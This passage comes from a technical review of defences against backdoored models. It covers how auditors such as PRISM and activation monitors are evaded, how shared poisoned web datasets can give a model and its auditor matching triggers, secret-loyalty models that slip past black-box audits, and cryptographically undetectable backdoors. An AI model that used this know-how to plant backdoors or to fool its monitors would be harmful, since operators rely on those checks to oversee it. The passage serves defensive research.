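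These rates are low for such extreme streams, but far above PRISM's average of 0.8% on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues argue that a flood cannot corrupt the statistics because PRISM updates them only with images it accepts. Elsewhere, they write that whichever kind of image dominates the stream influences the statistics. Both statements could be partly right if a few triggered images get through. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images carry the trigger and the other 100 come equally from ten classes. If PRISM wrongly accepts 5% of the triggered images, 45 of them enter the statistics for the target class, which has only about ten clean images. The threshold for that class would then fall. However, an operator could notice such a flood without an auditor, because at least 90% of the classifier's predictions would be the same label.

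PRISM has no image prototypes at first, which could make it most vulnerable at the start. To test this, Xu and colleagues filled the first batch entirely with triggered images and continued with streams that were 10%, 25% or 50% poisoned. The highest attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.9%, with a faint picture as the trigger and half of the stream poisoned. After a clean first batch, the rate for the same stream was 8.0%, so the poisoned start added only about 3 points. PRISM also starts with text prototypes, which an attacker cannot change by sending images.

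The shared image is harder to protect. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so a word written in a picture can count as evidence for the class it names. Xu and colleagues wrote the word "Plane" in red, about a fifth of the image's height, in the bottom-left corner of CIFAR-10 images. CLIP alone labelled 60.1% of these images as airplanes. With PRISM, the attack success rate was 15.6%, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary trigger. The image prototypes probably account for much of the difference between CLIP and PRISM, because a frog with a word in the corner does not look much like the airplanes that PRISM has already accepted.

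Even so, about one in six attacks succeeded against an auditor that nobody had tampered with. Xu and colleagues suggest describing each class to the auditor with reference images instead of text, but they do not report testing this. They also cite their own earlier work on using CLIP to create adversarial attacks, which alter an image so that models give it a label the attacker chose, but their tests of PRISM do not include these. Because CLIP is public, an attacker can download the auditor and practise against it.

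### A backdoored auditor

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the auditor. Xu and colleagues compared a clean auditor with three compromised ones, using CIFAR-10 and a patch trigger in the classifier. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Auditor | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 93.9 | 0.2 |
| Different trigger from the classifier | 93.6 | 0.8 |
| Same trigger, different target label | 93.9 | 0.0 |
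| Same trigger, same target label | 93.7 | 100 |

PRISM's margin explains this pattern. Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign as "speed limit". If the auditor's backdoor has a different trigger, the sticker does not activate that backdoor. PRISM then rejects the label, as in the earlier example, where support was 0.20 for "speed limit" and 0.28 for "stop sign".

If the sticker also raises the auditor's support for "no entry" to, say, 0.35, the margin for "speed limit" falls to $e^{-0.15}=0.861$, and PRISM rejects "speed limit" even more clearly. But if the sticker raises the auditor's support for "speed limit" to, say, 0.35, against 0.28 for "stop sign", the margin is $e^{0.07}=1.073$. PRISM then accepts the false label and adds the image to the prototype for "speed limit".

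The low rates in the middle two rows make a compromised auditor look safer than it is. In the example with two targets, PRISM would replace "speed limit" with the auditor's choice, "no entry", which is also wrong. The attack success rate counts only outputs that match the classifier's target, so this error would be scored as a successful defence.

An attacker could also use the auditor's trigger alone. A clean classifier would correctly label the stop sign, but the backdoored auditor could make PRISM replace that label with a false one. The auditor makes this attack possible, and the published rates do not cover it. If the system withheld its answer when the classifier and auditor disagreed, instead of substituting the auditor's label, these errors would become false alarms.

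Clean accuracy varied by only 0.3 points across the four auditors, so an operator could not use it to identify the compromised ones. The results come from one dataset and one simple attack on the classifier. They clearly show that a shared trigger and target defeat PRISM, but they are weaker evidence that every other combination is harmless.

### Using a weak clean model to check a specialist

Operators in specialised fields may have to choose between a clean auditor that knows little about the task and an expert one they cannot trust. Xu and colleagues studied this problem with LC25000, a set of microscope images of tissue. The classifier had a backdoor, and the researchers put one with the same trigger and target in QuiltNet, a vision-language model specialised in such images. Only CLIP, a general-purpose model, was clean.

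They connected the models in a chain and applied PRISM twice. CLIP first audits QuiltNet, as if QuiltNet were the classifier, and corrects labels that have unusually little support. The corrected version of QuiltNet then audits the real classifier. These are the results in per cent:

| Arrangement | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| CLIP alone | 53.7 | 0.6 |
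| QuiltNet alone | 75.2 | 98.1 |
| CLIP audits the classifier | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| QuiltNet audits the classifier | 96.4 | 98.4 |
| CLIP audits QuiltNet | 79.2 | 3.2 |
| CLIP audits QuiltNet, which then audits the classifier | 95.8 | 4.5 |

Without CLIP, QuiltNet accepts the classifier's false labels, and 98.4% of attacks succeed. The chain reduces the success rate to 4.5%. CLIP alone gives slightly better protection, but it rejects so many correct labels that accuracy falls to 87.9%. As with traffic signs, CLIP can detect attacks even on images it often mislabels, and QuiltNet can supply most of the specialist knowledge.

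The chain also raises the error rate on clean images from 1.3% to 4.2%, which could matter more to a hospital than a rare attack. The experiment covers only one medical dataset, so it does not establish how well a general model can check specialist models in other fields. If CLIP had the same backdoor, it would accept QuiltNet's false labels, and the chain would fail.

### Whether one attack can compromise both models

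Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to give two models the same trigger and target, because this would require coordinated attacks on two separate supply chains, one of which produces a widely examined public model. This is a good argument when the protected model and the auditor have nothing in common, as may be the case when a company trains a small classifier only on photographs from its own cameras.

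Many other models learn from the same web pages. PRISM's CLIP auditor uses public weights trained on LAION-2B, a large collection of web images with captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could tamper with other datasets in the LAION family. These datasets contain captions and web addresses but not the images, which each developer has to download. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses.

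The $60 attack on LAION-400M works this way. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined. The attacker cannot change the captions but can use them to choose which domains to buy. To plant a backdoor, an attacker could look for image addresses whose captions mention airplanes and replace those images with pictures that contain the trigger.

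Every developer who downloads the images after the purchase receives the same poison, so two models trained on them could learn the same trigger and target, the combination that defeated PRISM. The attacker would not have to break into either company or coordinate two attacks. The models could also differ in size, if the result of Souly and colleagues' 250-document study extends to other backdoors.

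Carlini and colleagues describe a similar risk for text. Some datasets use periodic copies of Wikipedia, whose editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. However, the copying process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. The poisoned version stays in the dataset after editors repair the live page, and any language model trained on that copy can learn from it.

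Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset when they published their work. Their results show that one attack could reach the training sets of both a classifier and its auditor, which undermines the claim that full collusion always requires two supply-chain attacks. But they did not plant a matching backdoor in the two models, so the results do not show how often both would learn a working backdoor.

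*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis" that systems built on the same pretrained model or training data tend to fail on the same cases. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that GPT models were a nearly universal choice for an agent's central model. An operator who buys a protected agent and an auditing agent from two suppliers may therefore receive the same underlying model twice.

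### Correlated errors

Comparing the mistakes of different models is one way to estimate how independent they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

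Different brand names are poor evidence that two models are independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for these shared features. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

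An auditor is weaker when it makes the same mistakes as the protected model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grader. An auditor that compares the protected model's answer with its own would miss shared errors for the same reason.

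Models from different companies also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one explanation, but similar training on human feedback and similar architectures could also contribute.

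Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with shared training. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that models can agree because some questions are easy and others hard. Suppose that two models make independent mistakes, and each answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly. If half of the questions are easy, each model has an overall accuracy of 60%. A calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 52% of the questions:

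$$0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$$

The actual rate is 82% on easy questions and 58% on hard ones, an average of 70%. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by looking only at questions that both models get wrong, but some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Ordinary errors also reveal little about backdoors. The studies give reason to doubt that two models are independent, but they do not measure how often two models share a backdoor.

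Adding more copies of the same auditor gives little extra protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that used the same model. If $N$ forecasters have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

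Ten copies of a model are only as useful as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies could be as useful as more than about 1.5. Copies help even less against backdoors, because exact copies all have the same backdoor.

### Traits passed on through distillation

Two models can also be related through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Developers often use distillation to make a smaller model, which could then serve as an auditor. In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait of the teacher from data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the idea, showed that a teacher could pass on its preference for an animal through data from which they had removed every mention of that animal. The German number lists in *Homeopathic Learning* are a related case in which the behaviour depended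 on a trigger.

Both effects are strongest or best established between copies of one model, and researchers disagree about whether they can occur between different models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start training from the same initial weights. On this account, the teacher's preference changes its outputs in an arbitrary way, and only a student with a similar internal structure can learn the preference from those changes. If so, an operator could avoid the problem by choosing an auditor trained from different initial weights.

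Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions. They trained teacher models to prefer an animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained student models on the lists. They compared the students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical increase in those cases. Pythia and OLMo are two families of small language models.

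| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in the probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

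All of these shares were well above chance, so transfer does not strictly require identical initial weights. But transfer between different models was usually weak, and the strongest cases among the Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also notes that other researchers have found the effect brittle. Using a different model family therefore seems to reduce the risk substantially but not remove it.

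Results were less reassuring for another form of distillation, in which the student wrote its own text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and that using the same model for both did not consistently increase transfer. The students' training text never mentioned bears, so a filter that checked only the text would have missed the transfer.

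These experiments used small models and harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours. They did not test whether a backdoor can pass between model families in this way. The results still give operators a reason to check whether the auditor learned from the protected model, or whether both learned from the same teacher. In either case, evidence that their original training data differed is not enough to show that the two are independent.

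### What independence is worth

A simple calculation shows why a shared source matters so much. Suppose that each model has a 1% chance of being compromised. The true rates are unknown, so this figure is only an illustration. If the compromises are independent, the chance that both models are compromised is

$$0.01\times0.01=0.0001,\qquad\text{or }0.01\%.$$

Now suppose that half of each model's compromises come from a source that always affects both, such as a poisoned dataset that both developers use. Let $p$ be the chance that one model is compromised and $c$ the share of compromises with a common source. The chance that both are compromised is approximately

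$$cp+\left((1-c)p\right)^2=0.005+0.000025\approx0.5\%.$$

This is about 50 times the figure for independent compromises. Even if only 1% of compromises have a shared origin, the chance that both the model and the auditor are compromised almost doubles, from 0.01% to 0.02%. If 10% do, it rises to about 0.11%.

The difference is probably larger for attacks that defeat PRISM. Two unrelated attackers would rarely choose the same trigger and target, so most independent double compromises would not produce full collusion. A shared dataset could teach both models the same combination. The auditor still helps somewhat in this example, because half of the protected model's compromises do not affect the auditor. But it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, whereas an operator who assumed independence would expect 0.01%.

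### Establishing a root of trust

A chain of auditors needs a root of trust, one component that the operator has good reason to believe is clean. Xu and colleagues use CLIP as this component but do not explain how an operator could verify that it is clean. Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, so the operator has to rely on evidence about where the component came from and who could have changed it.

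For a model, that evidence starts with the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash for each item, a short code computed from its contents. If somebody replaces an image at an old address, the new image's hash will not match, and the developer can discard it. Six of the ten datasets they studied have adopted such checks. The checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and they cannot reveal poison that was already present when the maintainer computed the hashes. For copies of sites such as Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest visiting pages in random order, or waiting long enough for editors to reverse malicious changes.

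After choosing an auditor, the operator can record a hash of its weights and check it each time the system starts to detect a later substitution. A matching hash proves that the file has not changed, but not that it was clean to begin with.

An operator should also compare the training histories of the two models. The suppliers would need to disclose the pretraining datasets and download dates, any base models, and any teachers used in distillation. Dates can be useful because, if the auditor's developers downloaded their data before an attacker bought a domain, that data cannot include images the attacker later put there. If suppliers refuse, the operator can test both models on questions with known answers and see how often they make the same mistakes. A high rate is a reason to choose another auditor, while a low rate is mildly reassuring but does not rule out a shared trigger.

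Any update to the auditor could compromise it. Huang, Chang and colleagues found in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that attackers can poison guard models that developers retrain on newly discovered attacks. An operator can keep an older, verified version of the auditor and compare its decisions with those of each update before switching. The older version may miss new attacks, so relying on it indefinitely would also be unsafe.

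In systems that take actions, the root of trust can be a permission check instead of a model. A check like Leong's follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, so poisoned web pages cannot plant a backdoor in it. The operator still has to protect the check's code and secret keys, and the check cannot judge whether an image shows a stop sign.

That judgement requires a model, but the medical experiment suggests that the trusted model can be much weaker than the one it checks. An operator could therefore prioritise a verifiable origin over accuracy when choosing the first model in a chain, or even train a small auditor on data that people have checked by hand. It is unclear whether such an auditor would have broad enough capabilities to replace CLIP, because CLIP's breadth comes from training on the kind of web-scale data that is hard to verify.

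## What can be found from outside and from inside a model

If operators could examine a component and tell whether it had a backdoor, they would not have to rely on its origin. How much an examination reveals depends on the examiner's access, because a backdoor leaves different evidence outside and inside the model, and sometimes leaves none.

| What the defender can see | Evidence a backdoor can leave | When it leaves none |
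|---|---|---|
| Answers to test queries | The hidden behaviour itself | No query contains the trigger |
| Training data | The poisoned examples | The examples look ordinary, or the attacker changed the weights directly |
| Weights | An unusually easy route to the attacker's target | The backdoor is faint or resembles normal learning |
| Activations at run time | An unusual internal state | The trigger is absent, or the internal state looks normal |
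| Inputs and outputs at run time | An answer that does not fit the input | The trigger is absent, or the answer is plausible |

### Test queries

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how often an auditor with only black-box access finds a hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to have a "narrow secret loyalty" to one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged violence, sabotage or similar acts. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Because the trigger is a situation rather than a fixed phrase, a filter has no string to search for.

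In new conversations that matched the trigger, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that were about the same politician but lacked the extreme intent, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger carried out the audits themselves, without using the weights or activations. They wrote five kinds of prompt, including some that asked the model directly about its loyalties, some that supplied the start of a confession for the model to continue, and some that let the model write both sides of a conversation. They collected 150 answers from each model at each of five levels of prior knowledge, and checked by hand every answer an automated judge flagged. The table shows the percentage of answers that revealed the loyalty.

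| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The politician | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Both the situation and the politician | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

None of the 1,350 answers in the first three rows revealed anything. Even an auditor who knew the situation had to guess the politician.

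The researchers also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. Petri ran 20 audits of each model at each level, and it too never activated the loyalty at the first three levels. With full knowledge, it activated the loyalty in 40% to 50% of audits. However, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no secret loyalty, gave similar-looking answers in 70% of its audits. An auditor therefore needs a clean model for comparison, which a buyer may not have.

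A short calculation shows why random queries do even worse. Suppose that one ordinary conversation in a million matches the trigger, and that the model then misbehaves 70% of the time. The chance of at least one bad answer in $n$ random conversations is

$$1-\left(1-0.7\times10^{-6}\right)^n$$

With 10,000 conversations, the chance is 0.7%. To reach 95%, the auditor would need about 4.3 million conversations, and someone would have to recognise the bad answer among them. A fixed phrase can be far rarer. A trigger of three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, is one of $10^{12}$ possible phrases.

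Auditors can improve their chances by testing likely triggers. Pairing 100 people or organisations with 50 situations gives 5,000 possible triggers. At 20 Petri audits each, testing them all would take 100,000 audits, and the real trigger might not be among them. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors would have to narrow the candidates first, for example by asking who would have a motive to plant a loyalty in the model.

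Queries are better at confirming a suspicion. When the researchers told the auditor the situation and varied the politician's name, 18% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers revealed the loyalty when the name was right, compared with 4% to 8% for each of four other names. Each rate comes from 50 answers, so the difference is only suggestive.

The zeros also don't rule out a low rate of detectable behaviour, because a model whose loyalty showed in 2% of its answers would still pass a test of 150 answers about 5% of the time. The loyalty was also less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the prepared ones, so Petri may sometimes have created the right situation without the behaviour appearing. The study gives good evidence that these black-box methods miss a narrow trigger, but it did not test whether a defender with access to the weights would do better.

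### Training data

Someone who holds the training data can look for a backdoor without activating it, because the poisoned examples contain both the trigger and the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The instructions did not mention a politician or a loyalty.

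In the most heavily poisoned dataset, the monitor gave its top rating to seven conversations, five of which were poisoned. Three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned in the next dataset, and one of three in the last. This is much better than the black-box audits did, although the numbers are tiny. A sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations in the three datasets, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations.

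Lamerton and Roger point out that finding one poisoned example can be enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 is useful only when a large share of the data is poisoned. Poison made up 0.00016% of the training text for Souly and colleagues' largest model. If all documents were about the same length, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned one, so a defender would have to screen the whole dataset.

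The loyalty's training examples also openly encouraged extreme acts, which makes them easy to notice. *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoned examples can look harmless. Screening the fine-tuning data with a guard model greatly weakened five older attacks whose examples contained harmful text. Harmless-looking poisoned examples passed the guard, and models trained on them still gave harmful answers when the trigger was present.

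Content screening can check whether each training example is acceptable, but acceptable examples may still teach the model something dangerous in combination. The German number lists of Clarke and colleagues worked in a similar way, since no single list contained anything objectionable. Checks on who supplied the data can still help in such cases.

### Weights

A backdoor is always contained in the model's weights, but the defender has to distinguish it from everything else the model has learned. Earlier methods such as Neural Cleanse look for a small patch that changes the model's answer. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, instead measure how easily an image classifier adapts towards each class. They reason that a backdoor has already created a shortcut to its target class, so training the model further towards that class should require only a small change to the weights, in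 a direction they already support.

For each class $c$, the auditor freezes the weights $W$ of one layer and trains a small adapter on images of that class. If the adapter changes the layer by $\Delta W_c$, the relative size of the change and its alignment with the existing weights are

$$E_c=\frac{\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert},\qquad C_c=\frac{\langle W,\Delta W_c\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W_c\rVert}$$

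The auditor converts both numbers to a common scale, $z$, which measures how far a class lies from the median class, and computes

$$P_c=z_C(c)-z_E(c)$$

The class with the highest score is the suspected target. For example, a class whose alignment is 2 units above the median and whose change is 1.5 units below the median scores 3.5, while a typical class scores about 0. Size alone identified the right class in 73.3% of the tested models, alignment alone in 67.2%, and the combined score in 86.7%.

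The auditor runs the test twice, once with a small set of clean images and once with images generated from the model itself. In one set of 89 compromised models, the two runs identified the same class for about 70% of the models, and that class was the real target in 98.4% of those cases. If the results differ, the auditor treats several classes as possible targets.

These results come from models whose training data was 20% poisoned. On the same task, Neural Cleanse identified 35.1% of targets, and MM-BD, a method that needs the weights but no images, identified 80.0%. With less poison, the evidence in the weights becomes much fainter. These are the results of *LoRA as Oracle* for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

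| Share of training data poisoned | Average number of suspects | Real target among the suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 96% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 83% |
| 5% | 2.3 | 79% |
| 1% | 3.1 | 42% |

At 1%, the method is only a little better than guessing, because three classes picked at random would include the target 30% of the time. Clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label, are also hard to find this way. Arazzi and Nocera call them the most adversarial case for a defender who reads the weights.

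All the models in these comparisons had a backdoor. The ranking always puts one class first, even for a clean model, so the identification rates do not show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. The method also needs a list of classes to test, which a language model that writes free text does not have.

An attacker who controls training could try to make the target class look ordinary on both measures. The detection rates above are little evidence of how often such an attacker would be caught, because they come from attacks that poison the data but don't change the training procedure.

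### Activations at run time

A defender who monitors activations can wait for the trigger and then look for its internal effects. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this idea in *MECHAUDIT-40*. They collected 40 attacks on language models in eight categories, including persuasive prompts, instructions hidden in documents, poisoned memory and backdoors, and ran each one against five open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. For each combination of attack and model, they matched 500 attacked inputs with clean inputs for the same tasks, which gave 100,000 pairs.

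Their detector, MechAudit, records the activations in every layer when the model reaches the end of the prompt, before it starts to answer. A classifier compares this record with those of known attacks. A separate measure calculates how far the record lies from the model's normal activations, so that an unfamiliar attack can also raise an alarm. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ their thresholds, MechAudit raises an alarm when

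$$s_1\geq\tau_1\quad\text{or}\quad s_2\geq\tau_2$$

Guo and colleagues set MechAudit's thresholds on harmless inputs, aiming for at most 1% false alarms in total. They then tested it on each attack after training it only on the other 39. It detected 81.1% of attacked inputs and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. It still detected 78.1% when they withheld the attack's whole category from training, so it generalises well to new attacks. Detection fell to 5% when they used thresholds from other models on an unfamiliar model and attack category, so the detector needs fresh calibration for new models.

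MechAudit detected backdoors less often than other attacks, with an average detection rate of 64% for the five backdoor attacks and 84% for the other 35. Detection rates also varied widely between models. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of attacked inputs that MechAudit detected, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Backdoor | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 3 | GPT-OSS |
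|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 77 / 39 | 13 / 27 | 67 / 54 | 53 / 6 | 43 / 25 |
| Universal Jailbreak Backdoors | 71 / 20 | 5 / 23 | 92 / 82 | 97 / 26 | 5 / 1 |
| Instructions as Backdoors | 0 / 87 | 99 / 48 | 63 / 78 | 92 / 3 | 83 / 19 |
| BadEdit | 82 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 23 / 1 |
| BadAgent | 63 / 38 | 71 / 46 | 67 / 52 | 81 / 19 | 71 / 37 |

The most successful backdoor in the table, Instructions as Backdoors on Qwen3, worked 87% of the time, but MechAudit never detected it. By contrast, MechAudit detected nearly every BadEdit input on three of the models, although that attack almost never worked. BadEdit changes the weights directly, so the detector may have responded to the altered weights rather than to an active backdoor. Guo and colleagues did not include harmlessly edited models for comparison, and they warn that an alarm does not prove that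 anyone tampered with the weights.

The success rates are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues write that Gemma learned the Instructions as Backdoors attack faithfully and that DeepSeek learned it only weakly, but the success rates suggest the reverse. They also write that Qwen3 learned it faithfully, so the complete miss on that model remains a serious failure.

An alarm also does not reliably show whether an attack worked. Guo and colleagues tried to separate successful from failed attacks by their activations, but the AUROC was about 0.51, barely better than guessing. The internal change occurs when the model processes the input, even if the model then refuses to comply.

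One control experiment favours external defences. A simple classifier that used only the text of the prompt detected 92.7% of inputs from unfamiliar attacks, more than MechAudit did at the same false-alarm rate. However, it detected fewer than half of the inputs for three of the 40 attacks, including one it missed completely, while MechAudit's lowest average for any attack was 50.4%. In this test, activations helped mainly with attacks that were hard to detect from the text.

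In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) used activations for a narrower task, detecting harmful content. They trained a small network, with 12.6 million parameters, to label inputs to Llama-3.1-8B as harmful or harmless from the final layer's activations at the last word fragment of each input. They report F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, all public datasets. F1 combines the share of harmful inputs detected with the share of alarms that were correct.

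The 99% comes from the undisguised requests in WildJailbreak, so it is not evidence of resistance to attack. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe did slightly better than WildGuard (82%) and LlamaGuard 3 (77%), which are hundreds of times larger. On BeaverTails, WildGuard scored 84% and the best guard 90%. Khatri and colleagues took the guards' scores from other papers. They trained their probe on examples from the same collections as the test, which gives it an advantage.

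Khatri and colleagues' main argument is that an attacker who can only write prompts cannot see the activations, so the defender has information that the attacker lacks. This is reasonable for ordinary users, but it does not hold for an attacker who trained the model and may know more about its activations than the defender does. Their threat model excludes that attacker, and they leave tests of adversarial robustness to future work. They did not test a backdoored model, and their probe detects harm, so there is no reason to expect it to flag a backdoor that produces a biased recommendation.

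MechAudit's tests included backdoored models, but none of the attackers had tried to make triggered activations look normal. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to an activation monitor can evade it. The sleeper-agent probes were not tested against such attackers either, so most of the evidence for internal monitoring still comes from tests in which the attacker ignored the monitor. Calibration is a further problem, because a defender who receives a compromised model has to record its "normal" activations from that model.

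### What a run-time auditor can see

People who favour external layers can accept that black-box audits miss narrow triggers but argue that this matters less at run time. An auditor that checks every answer does not have to search for the trigger, because the backdoor does no harm until the attacker sends the trigger or it occurs on its own. The auditor will check even the one conversation in a million that a tester would almost never find.

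This works when the answer is visibly wrong for the input, as when PRISM checks a stop sign that the classifier has labelled "speed limit". A guard could also recognise gibberish or instructions for violence. It might even detect the secret loyalty, since encouraging a user to commit sabotage is unacceptable whichever politician it helps.

Lamerton and Roger's automated judge gives some indirect evidence about how well a run-time guard would work, though they did not test one. The judge agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 prepared conversations, and all five mistakes were false alarms. It had a description of the loyalty, including the politician's name, so its task was easier than a guard's would be. It also failed to return a verdict on 0.8% of messages because of content restrictions, mostly in conversations that contained the trigger. An operator should therefore treat a missing verdict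 as an alarm.

The reply is much weaker when each answer is plausible. Suppose a clean assistant recommends a certain company to 30% of users who ask for advice, and a trigger raises this to 40%. No single recommendation is wrong, so an auditor has no grounds to reject one. A statistical test would need about 170 triggered answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. The auditor would also need some idea of the trigger to know which answers to group together.

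Subtly unsafe code, like the code the sleeper-agent model wrote, contains an error that only an auditor with enough security skill can find. Even a clean, independent auditor that could see both the prompt and the code would approve the answer if it missed the vulnerability.

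## Mathematical limits on detection and filtering

A theorem can cover every possible audit, including those not yet invented, whereas an experiment can only show that a particular audit missed a particular backdoor. The proofs assume that certain problems would take any computer impractically long to solve. These assumptions are unproven, though much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones. Most of the proofs also concern an attacker who builds or rewrites the model, and who is therefore much more powerful than one who can only add documents to its training data.

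### Backdoors that no inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the company's classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only send queries to the classifier. White-box undetectability is much stronger because it also covers testers who can read every weight.

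The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign messages and publishes a second key that lets anyone check the signatures. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The malicious trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier works as usual. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers.

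This construction works for any classifier if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). In that case, no black-box audit can find every backdoor. The trigger also differs from one input to the next, so a defender who records some triggered inputs cannot use them to produce another.

The result is much weaker against a defender who reads the weights, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check. The check contains the public key, so a defender who found the check could copy it into an external filter that would recognise every triggered input.

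Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. The same team proves that a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but its weights no longer change under gradient descent, the standard training method. However, a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it learned nothing.

The white-box result covers a narrow class of models that use random features. In the main example, the classifier computes

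$$h(x)=\text{sign}\left(\sum_{i} w_i\cos\left(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\right)\right)$$

An honest trainer chooses the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random, leaves them fixed and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker instead draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so the classifier's answer. A defender would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to distinguish the two distributions, and cryptographers use these same problems to protect data against quantum computers.

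The attacker trains on clean data and follows the prescribed procedure exactly, apart from the random numbers. A screen on the training data would find nothing because the data is not poisoned. The spectral method of Tran, Li and Madry would fail too, unless it could break the cryptography. A second proof, under a different assumption, covers networks with one hidden layer of random units.

Modern image classifiers and language models adjust all their layers during training, and neither proof shows that the hidden pattern would survive this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. The construction also has a weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. It uses the same secret vector for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the vector by subtracting one from the other.

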